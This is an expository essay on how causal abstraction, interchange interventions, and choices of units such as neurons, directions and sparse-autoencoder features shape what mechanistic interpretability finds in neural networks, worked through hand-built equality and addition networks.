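# How causal assumptions shape what interpretability methods find in neural networks

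## What is a causal explanation of a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the form of the steps, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in them, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the method that the trained network uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out from the network's internals. Much of their work aims at a causal explanation, which pairs a simple algorithm with a claim about which part of the network carries out each of its steps. The claim is causal because it implies that changing a part of the network should alter the output in the same way that changing the corresponding step alters the algorithm's result.

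The weights of a neural network and the functions that connect them already settle every low-level causal fact about it, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). In that sense, we already have a causal account of any network. But a list of these facts can run to billions of numbers, and it gives a person no grasp of the principles at work. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake of devising a simple algorithm for the task and assuming that the network uses it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm is a correct simplification of a network and when it is only plausible.

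### Activations and what they contain

A network does its arithmetic in layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The number a unit produces for a particular input is its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Language models have more complicated layers, but their internal state at every stage is still a long list of activations.

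One way to study activations is with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered grammatical structure, factual knowledge and the truthfulness of statements from language models, and the models' internal states contain much more information than their next-word predictions reveal.

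That richness is also a problem, because a network may not use everything it contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a probe detects a correlation between activations and what lies upstream of them, but whether the network uses the information depends on what the activations do downstream.

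*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that adds three digits i, j and k. Its one hidden layer has three units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output unit multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The first and third units have no effect on the output because their weights are zero, so changing either one would still leave the output at 6. Yet a probe can recover i + j and k from these two units without error, and a researcher might well conclude, wrongly, that the network first adds i to j and then adds k.

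To learn whether a network uses an activation, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens. The researcher also needs to know what *should* happen if the proposed explanation is right, which requires stating the proposed algorithm precisely.

### An algorithm as a causal model

A standard example is the hierarchical equality task, in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. The answer is "yes" for a pair of triangles and a pair of squares, because both pairs are equal. It is also "yes" for a triangle with a square and a circle with a star, because both pairs are unequal. The answer is "no" for a pair of triangles and a circle with a star, because only one pair is equal. The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983 as a test of abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at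 it, while pigeons and other primates have not shown success, as Geiger, Harding and Icard report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

The obvious algorithm for the task can be written as a small circuit. Each of the four inputs, A1 to A4, is 0 or 1, representing one of two kinds of object. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1, meaning "yes", if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise.

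This circuit is a causal model. A causal model has a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from certain other variables, called its parents. A1 and A2 are the parents of B1. To run the model, we start with the variables that have no parents and work forward. To intervene on it, we replace a variable's mechanism with a constant and run the model again. Supplying an input is itself an intervention on A1 to A4. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs are equal, so B1, B2 and C are all 1. If we then force B1 to 0, A1, A2 and B2 keep their values, because an intervention only affects variables downstream. But C drops to 0, which is the answer for an unequal first pair, even though the first pair is equal.

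Interventions are necessary because inputs and outputs alone do not determine the algorithm. With only two kinds of object, the right answer is "yes" exactly when the input contains an even number of 1s. A circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compares the results, gives the same answer as the original on all sixteen inputs. A program that counts the 1s without comparing any objects also gives the same answers. We can distinguish these algorithms only by their intermediate variables.

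### An interchange intervention in numbers

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a neural network with weights chosen by hand so that it implements the circuit. It has four input units, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. For an input x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ the first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum, p, is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. The sum of h₃ and h₄, q, is the size of the difference between x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit weights these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and applies ReLU once more:

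Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of zero means "yes", and anything above zero means "no". If both pairs are equal, p and q are 0 and so is Y. If both are unequal, p and q are 1, the sum is −1.98, and ReLU turns it into 0. If only one pair is equal, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which counts as "no". The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99 instead, the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs are unequal, would produce 1.98, wrongly giving "no".

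An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis that h₁ and h₂ together play the same causal role as B1. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input separately, copies the activations of h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. The researcher then makes the same exchange for B1 in the circuit and compares the two outputs.

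In one example, the base is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the base, all four units of the first hidden layer are 0 and the network outputs "yes". On the source, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Copying these two values into the base run makes p equal to 1 while q stays at 0, so Y becomes 0.01 and the output changes to "no". In the circuit, B1 is 0 on the source, and setting it to 0 on the base changes C from 1 to 0, which matches the network's change from "yes" to "no".

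This is a rather weak test. The source and the base have the same second pair, so the swap makes the first hidden layer identical to the one in the source run, and the network can only repeat its output from that run. The source (1, 0, 1, 0) provides a stronger test. The network outputs "yes" for both this source and the base, but according to the circuit, mixing the two runs should produce "no".

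| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Second hidden layer | Y | B1, B2, C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from that source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from that source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |

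The prediction holds. Neither run contained a "no", but the swap produced one because the network compares whatever values are in h₁ and h₂ with those in h₃ and h₄.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

An explanation requires more than two successful swaps, and the theory specifies what else is needed. Its central condition comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which is not about neural networks. The paper examines when two causal models at different levels of detail, such as the motions of molecules and the temperature of a gas, describe the same system.

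Call the detailed, low-level model L and the simple, high-level one H. Relating them takes two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of L into a state of H. The other, ω, turns each permitted intervention on L into an intervention on H. Write Run(L, i) for the state that L reaches under the intervention i. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. On the left one intervenes on the network and translates the state that results. On the right one translates the intervention first and carries it out in the algorithm. The two routes must end in the same place. Both translations must also cover all of H, so that every high-level state and every permitted high-level intervention has something in L that corresponds to it, and ω must preserve order: if one intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation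 may not undo what the other's translation fixes.

Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate failure with a case from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it did harm and others that it did good. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. The current consensus is that LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore be the same intervention on total cholesterol but have opposite effects. No mechanism for heart disease could make the equation true, because the high-level variable combines two things that affect the heart differently.

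Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a general form of this consistency condition "the fundamental rule of abstraction". They note that researchers have not agreed on which of several related definitions suits which situation. Exact transformation is among the loosest, because it barely restricts how τ may mix the low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, proposed a series of stricter notions, ending with constructive abstraction. They considered it the cleanest and arguably the easiest to use, but expected weaker relations to fit some applications better.

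A constructive abstraction sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that the translation does not use. A map for each high-level variable computes its value from the joint values of the variables in its group. Together, these maps determine τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if the resulting pair satisfies the equation above. In the hand-built network, B1's group contains h₁ and h₂, B2's contains h₃ and h₄, and C's contains Y. The second hidden layer is left over. The map for B1 returns 1 if h₁ equals h₂ and 0 if not, and the map for C returns 1 if Y is zero or less.

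The maps need not cover every conceivable value. For example, no input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1. Setting both to 1 on the base (1, 1, 0, 0) would give p = 2 and Y = 0.02, a "no". But because the two units would be equal, the map for B1 would translate the state as an equal first pair, for which the circuit answers "yes". The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network only if interventions are limited to values that some input produces, as interchange interventions on one group at a time always are.

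In the 2021 paper with the adding network, Geiger and colleagues turned this theory into a method for neural networks. The researcher writes a candidate algorithm as a causal model, searches for parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and tests each proposed correspondence with interchange interventions. Geiger's team applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations ("every baker eats no bread"). A network built on the language model BERT got 88% of the test examples right, and its internals partially matched a tree-shaped algorithm from natural logic. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure. Even for BERT, which is tiny by present standards, the search took 154 rounds of experiments (14 variables times 11 layers), averaging more than an hour each.

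In a toy example one can check every case. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, do so for a larger hand-built network that solves the equality task with three shapes, where there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two. Nobody can run through all the inputs of a language model, and a trained network seldom satisfies the equation perfectly anyway. Researchers therefore usually report a score, the interchange-intervention accuracy or IIA. It is the probability that

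output of τ(Run(L, i)) = output of Run(H, ω(i))

when i is an interchange intervention drawn at random. Unlike the full condition, IIA compares only the outputs and ignores whether the intermediate variables match. If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

When the base and source inputs differ, a network's accuracy and its IIA can differ greatly. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab notes that networks can have perfect behaviour and imperfect IIA, and the adding network is an extreme case. It always adds correctly, but suppose a researcher takes its first hidden unit to be the algorithm's intermediate sum i + j, as the probe suggested. Swapping that unit never changes the output, so the network and the algorithm agree only when the base and source have the same i + j. Over all combinations of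 digits, the IIA is 6.7%.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. In the equality network, h₁ and h₂ together have an IIA of 100% for B1. If a researcher aligns B1 with h₁ alone and tries every combination of base and source, the score is 11 out of 16, or about 69%. That score should be compared with 50%, which is the score for swapping nothing, since the source has the same B1 as the base half of the time. Using h₁ alone falls short of 100% because h₁ is zero both when x₁ equals x₂ and when x₂ is larger, so a value of zero doesn't show whether the pair is equal.

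### What the researcher decides

Each of these scores depends on more than the network. The score fell from 100% to 69% because different *units* were chosen to stand for B1, while the network and the algorithm stayed the same. A researcher can try every grouping in a network with thirteen units, but in a large model they have to decide in advance whether to work with single neurons, whole layers or something in between.

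Researchers also choose the kind of *intervention*. Interchange interventions take their values from other inputs, but many researchers instead ablate a component, replacing its activations with zero or an average to remove its contribution. In the equality network, h₁ and h₂ are zero when the first pair is equal, so setting them to zero sets B1 to 1 instead of removing their contribution.

The hand-built network also has an unusually simple *form of encoding*, with two units that encode B1 and do nothing else. Standard training tends to spread a variable across many units that each serve several purposes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) studies a trained three-layer network on the equality task. It therefore uses distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn an alignment map, which is a reversible recoding of the activations,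 and makes the swap in the recoded space. Researchers have to decide how complex this recoding may be.

The result also depends on the *candidate algorithm*, because interchange interventions can only assess an algorithm that somebody has proposed. A high score for the circuit with B1 and B2 does not by itself rule out an untested rival. What counts as a high score depends on the *test*, which specifies the base and source inputs, the outputs to compare, and how much disagreement to tolerate. If the test leaves out every input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, for instance, h₁ alone scores 100%, because those are the only inputs on which it fails to register an unequal pair.

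## How does a causal model give an internal state its meaning?

When researchers say that h₃ and h₄ encode whether the second pair is equal, they give a meaning to two numbers. The network only subtracts, discards negative results and passes on what remains. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about brains, namely what makes a pattern of neural activity about one thing rather than another. They call the state the vehicle and what it represents the content.

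Correlation alone can't settle what an internal state represents. According to *Use and usability* (2026), if representing something only required correlating with it, a state could represent a wide variety of things, in the thin sense in which green leaves represent past sunlight. Correlation also gives no basis for calling a state wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a state that dogs normally trigger. If a horse triggers it in poor light, we want to say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that reading there is no mistake. Philosophers call this Fodor's disjunction problem.

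### Content from causal role

One popular answer is that a state gets its content from what sets it and what it affects. In the equality circuit, A3 and A4 set B2, and B2 helps set C. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues suppose that the inputs and output already have meanings. For example, A1 and A2 might stand for two shapes, A3 and A4 for two facial expressions, and C for "yes" or "no". B2 would then mean "the two faces have the same expression", because it is 1 when they do and the circuit needs that 1 to reach the right answer.

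In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ get this meaning from B2, the variable in the causal model that abstracts them. Using a different causal model may therefore change what h₃ and h₄ mean, even if the network's weights stay the same.

The assumption about inputs is a strong one for language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that their internal states might represent only how people represent the world, and not the world itself. A state's causal role inside the network cannot settle which of these it represents, because that role only carries over whatever meaning the inputs and outputs already have.

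### Information, use and possible error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns each of three criteria for representation that philosophers widely endorse into an experiment. The criteria are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property of the inputs, that the system uses that information to perform its task, and that the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

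*Information* here means mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before we observe the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe that predicts Z well on new inputs shows that I(Z; h) is above some threshold. If all sixteen inputs to the equality circuit are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the second pair is equal, and observing B2 removes all of it.

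To test for *use*, the researcher reduces the information about Z, leaves information about other properties alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also hurt performance, but it would not be evidence of use, because the model would still favor the singular. B2 passes this test easily, because replacing it with a coin toss makes C right half of the time instead of always.

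The test for *misrepresentation* starts with a mistake by the model. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that they indicate a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the suspicion was right.

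B2 can be wrong only if someone interferes with it. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), forcing B2 to 0 makes C wrong, and restoring it to 1 corrects C. But if we also force B1 to 0, the two errors cancel and C is correct, so repairing B2 alone would make C wrong. A state can misrepresent its input without any visible failure, so the test works only if the other relevant states are correct.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps criteria similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost as reliably as someone who reads it properly will arrive, so a correct representation can produce failure. And a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is as good as a perfect one for a driver who never leaves them. Yetman concludes that accuracy and inaccuracy explain nothing without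 the algorithm that uses the representation. This seems right, and it's a good reason to ascribe contents and algorithms together, as causal abstraction does. But it doesn't show that we can do without misrepresentation. The second map's side streets are wrong only because it is a map of Toronto, and we still need to know what makes it a map of Toronto.

### A circuit with no variable for the second pair

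Geiger and colleagues test the causal-role view with another circuit for the equality task, called the D circuit here to distinguish it from the original, the B circuit. In the D circuit, D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise. D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. The circuit therefore has no variable for whether the second pair is equal.

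We can still recover that result by setting B1 to D1, and B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This works because the answer is "yes" exactly when the pairs are both equal or both unequal, so the answer and the state of one pair determine the state of the other. For example, on (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair is equal, so D1 is 1. The second pair is unequal, so the answer is "no" and D2 is 0. D1 and D2 differ, so B2 is 0, which correctly marks the second pair as unequal.

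The recoding is reversible and turns the D circuit into the B circuit exactly, but the interventions become more complicated. In the B circuit, setting B1 to 0 leaves B2 alone and makes C the opposite of B2. Setting D1 to 0 in the D circuit doesn't have this effect, because nothing else depends on D1. To get the same effect, we also have to replace the rule for D2: 1 if A3 differs from A4, and 0 otherwise. (The recipe that Geiger and colleagues print for this case, with D1 at 1 and D2 as "A3 equals A4", actually sets B1 to 1.) On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the operations compare as follows.

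| Operation on the D circuit | D1 | D2 | C | B1, B2 after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Set D1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Set D1 to 0 and make D2 "A3 differs from A4" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row matches what happens in the B circuit. Setting only D1 unintentionally changes the recoded B2 and leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, to set B2 to 0, we would leave D1 unchanged and set D2 to the truth value of "A1 differs from A2".

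In these operations the researcher rewrites part of the circuit instead of fixing a value in it. Geiger and colleagues accept that we must then identify the vehicle through the operation, because it is no longer a unit or a set of activation values. On their account, the D circuit represents the first pair as equal, in a sense, when the operation "set B1 to 1" would not change its behaviour.

Over the sixteen inputs, D1 and D2 together determine the second pair, though neither alone carries any information about it. Replacing either one with a coin toss removes the information about the second pair, but the network's answers all stay correct when we replace D1 and fall to chance when we replace D2. Harding's test requires us to leave other information intact, but we can't remove the information about the second pair while preserving both the final answer and the state of the first pair. Whether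 the test counts the second pair as represented therefore depends on which of those two we choose to preserve.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the D circuit implements the B circuit, because the recoding gives a researcher complete control over every variable in B. This standard is generous, since under mild conditions a network counts as implementing any algorithm for its task if the recoding is unrestricted. They add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little, and they use new cases to judge how much it explains. Suppose a child who has solved the task with shapes and faces can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has an internal state for "the second pair is the same", arrows only have to feed into that state and the rest of the method carries over. A learner built like the D circuit has no such state. If we judge by new cases, which seems the better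 standard for predicting behaviour, the D circuit does not represent the second pair.

### An error or a messier algorithm

The B circuit makes mistakes only when someone interferes with it, but trained networks make mistakes without interference, and the disjunction problem then returns. For example, if h₄ in the hand-built network is stuck at zero, h₃ and h₄ are both zero when the second pair is (0, 1), just as they are when its two values are equal. The network therefore gives the wrong answer on the four inputs with (0, 1) as the second pair.

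We could say that the network follows the B circuit imperfectly and misrepresents (0, 1) as an equal pair. Or we could replace B2 with a variable that is 1 whenever A3 is not greater than A4, in which case the network follows the altered circuit perfectly and misrepresents nothing. Interchange interventions support the altered circuit. With h₃ and h₄ standing for the second pair, it predicts the output of every swap, while the original predicts 75%. The same two zeros mean "equal" under the original circuit and "not greater" under the altered one. Geiger and colleagues make the more general point that the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some causal models priority over others that may be more accurate.

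One reason to call the behaviour an error is that it tells an engineer what to repair. On (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, setting h₄ to 1 restores the correct "no". A simple algorithm is also more likely to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. And if a larger system detects the network's mistakes and pushes it to correct them, the B circuit describes the behaviour the network is moving towards, and the altered circuit describes only a temporary stage. However, the successful repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher chose equality as the property to correct. The repair shows that h₄ matters for equality, but not that tracking equality was ever the network's function.

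The case for the messier algorithm is strongest when the network makes no errors. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it did so perfectly. They used DAS to look for partial sums. Up to layer 4 of 12 they could locate X, Y and Z separately, and by layer 11 only the complete sum. In between, an algorithm that first adds X and Y matched the network better than one that first adds either of the other pairs, but the match was only partial. Since the network always gets the total right, it is more natural to conclude that it doesn't always compute X + Y than that it sometimes misrepresents X + Y.

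Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several simple algorithms and let the input decide which one applies. For some inputs, the combined model may have no intermediate variables. A model could score well on faithfulness by treating most inputs this way, so they also report how many inputs receive an algorithm with intermediate variables. This number trades off against IIA, the measure of faithfulness, but on addition and a Boolean logic task, combined models explained more inputs than single algorithms did at every level of faithfulness. If every input had its own rule, the combined model would fit perfectly, but it would only list the network's known behaviour and couldn't predict what the network does on new inputs.

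If we say that an internal state can be in error, something besides the activations has to set the standard. Harding stipulates a task and a measure of success. Many philosophers appeal to history instead. On their view, a state in a frog's brain means "fly" because it helped the frog's ancestors by carrying information about flies. For a network, the corresponding history would be its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that current use is a better standard. Developers may train a chatbot to predict the next word and then deploy it to answer factual questions. A state in the chatbot might track what people usually write about a subject. If what they write is a popular myth, the state does well by the standard of training but badly by the standard of current use.

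A state can have a function without anyone knowing about it. The Romans did not know which minerals made their concrete last in seawater, but the minerals still served that purpose. The proposal suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now give it. It also implies that a state's meaning can change when a company finds a new use for the model, even if every weight and activation stays the same.

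### Whether human categories are the right variables

A researcher who thought to test only "equal" on the damaged network would report a decent match with some errors, even though "not greater" matches perfectly. The apparent errors may therefore reflect a poor choice of concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this problem is general, because machines and people divide the world into different concepts. They cite a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single activation that correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would give the machine's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

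One reply is that longer descriptions in ordinary words are enough, as "not greater" is here. Hewitt and colleagues agree that such descriptions may exist, but think they soon become too cumbersome to combine and reuse. Their best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts comes from chess, where a team that included Kim extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This is more a reason to extend our vocabulary than to despair of human understanding. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) is more pessimistic, and holds that any division of a vast model into intelligible parts brings in human-made categories and boundaries.

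Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with cognitive ontologies, the lists of capacities, such as memory and attention, into which they divide the mind. According to *How to build a cognitive ontology*, one obstacle is that the mapping between capacities and brain mechanisms is many-to-many. In a neural network, such a mapping would rule out a constructive abstraction, which allows each low-level variable to belong to at most one high-level variable. The researcher would have to recode the activations or choose different variables. The paper proposes choosing categories by how well they organise behaviour across practical tasks. The expected result is a list that is more differentiated and more dependent on context than the traditional one.

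Coelho Mollo (2026) argues for applying this work cautiously to neural networks, to connect benchmarks with mechanistic interpretability. Benchmark designers usually name abilities in everyday terms, such as reasoning or reading comprehension, but a network may have no single variable that corresponds to any of these abilities.

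## How does the choice of units change the explanation?

A neural network's arithmetic forms a causal graph with one node for every activation, but for a language model that graph is far too big to read. To get a readable one, researchers have to keep some of its nodes, merge others or define new ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these choices and criticizes interpretability papers for often leaving their basic causal units undefined.

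### Layers, neurons, heads and directions

If we treat the whole first hidden layer of the hand-built equality network as one unit, copying all four of its activations from a source run always reproduces the source's answer. This shows that the information passes through the layer, but not how the layer encodes it. Treating each neuron as a unit gives more detail, but neither h₁ nor h₂ can represent B1 on its own.

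A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, such as h₁ + h₂. This sum is above zero exactly when the first pair is unequal, so it matches B1, though it doesn't show which object is larger. The second hidden layer holds the same sum in a single neuron, p. A researcher who considers only single neurons would therefore place the equality computation one layer later than a researcher who considers directions would.

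The choice of unit also limits how researchers can search a language model. Mueller and colleagues point out that a model has few layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but each layer has many causal roles, and intervening on a layer often has side effects. Researchers can test n neurons one at a time, but there are 2ⁿ sets of neurons. There are infinitely many directions, so finding a good one usually means training weights that are not part of the network. The result then depends partly on how that training went.

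Another natural unit is the attention head, a component of transformers, the networks behind most current language models. Transformers alternate between attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions to draw on. Heads are a useful unit for studying where in a sentence some information came from. But a head outputs a long list of numbers and usually does several jobs, so identifying the right head doesn't show which part of its output matters. When researchers ablate one head, others sometimes compensate.

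Researchers began to doubt that neurons were the right unit when they found that many of them respond to inputs with no apparent connection, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. This works if only a few features are active at a time. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can have other causes. For example, even if a network has no more features than neurons and the features' directions are at exact right angles, its neurons will still respond to multiple features if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

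### How a sparse autoencoder produces units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network for finding such directions without knowing in advance what they represent. The researcher records many activation vectors x at one place in the model and trains the autoencoder to reproduce them. The first step, encoding, computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

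The function σ sets negative or weak values to zero, and training pushes most strengths there, so only a few features stay active on any input. The second step, decoding, rebuilds the activations from those few:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one feature. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(f) is a penalty for using features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much error is worth accepting to save a feature, and also the total number of features, called the dictionary size. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which each feature is active and gives it a name.

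This procedure doesn't test what the network does with a feature, which is why Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational. To test a feature as a cause, a researcher changes its strength from fᵢ to fᵢ′ by adding (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activations, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Attributing the result to that feature assumes that the later layers respond to dᵢ as one variable and that the edit leaves the other variables unchanged. The second assumption can easily fail when there are more features than neurons, because the features' directions then overlap, and running the encoder on the edited activations may return new strengths for other features.

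Using an autoencoder to explain a model also assumes that the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, x − x̂, has little effect on the model's output. That part used to matter a great deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

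### Different dictionaries for the same layer

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the features are complete, with none missing, and atomic, with none that divide into others. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and compared them by moving features from one to another. A feature in the larger dictionary counted as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. (The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

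Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched features to the smallest dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it lacked. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of features had a match, which suggests that size accounts for most of the difference. The 43% depends on the similarity cutoff, which the team set near the point where adding a feature stopped reducing the error. For a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that point was a similarity of 0.4.

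To test whether features can be divided into smaller ones, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of all 49,152 features in one large dictionary. This autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the parts explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. They also come from an autoencoder with its own dictionary size and limit on active features, so there is no more reason to treat them as the network's basic units than there is for the original features.

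The penalty probably causes such combined features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Suppose that blue and square are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the penalty is the sum of the active strengths. With separate features, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

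With six features, a researcher can change blue to red, leave the shape alone and learn that a later layer depends only on colour. With nine, the same change requires switching off "blue square" and switching on "red square", and the graph has nine possible causes although the network has only two variables. Leask and colleagues conclude that there is no single right dictionary size and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. When they used single features to detect known properties, such as the language of a text, the best size varied between datasets.

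### A graph of a substitute network

Sparse autoencoders describe activations at one point in a network. To follow a computation, researchers also use transcoders, which take the input of an MLP block and predict its output through a sparse set of features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of several later MLP blocks. Substituting them for the original MLP blocks gives a replacement model whose units people can try to label. An attribution graph then shows how the active features lead to the output on one prompt.

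The transcoders are imperfect, so the team adds error terms equal to the difference between each block's real output and the transcoders' prediction. The replacement then gives the same output as the original on that prompt. But the error terms absorb everything the features miss, and they appear in the graph as unexplained causes. The method also fixes the attention patterns at their values from the original run, so each feature's direct contribution to a later one is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and the contributions can be added up.

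Fixing part of a network in this way has a cost. The equality network has no attention, but we can freeze the on or off state of each ReLU instead. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the units h₂, h₃ and h₄ are off. With every state frozen, q is always 0 and the formula for the output reduces to

Y = p − 0.99p = 0.01(x₁ − x₂).

This gives the correct output for that input, 0.01, meaning "no", but it also implies that x₃ has no influence. In the real network, changing x₃ to 1 makes both pairs unequal and changes the answer to "yes". Similarly, a graph built with frozen attention may show that information came from the word "Dallas", but not why the model attended to that word.

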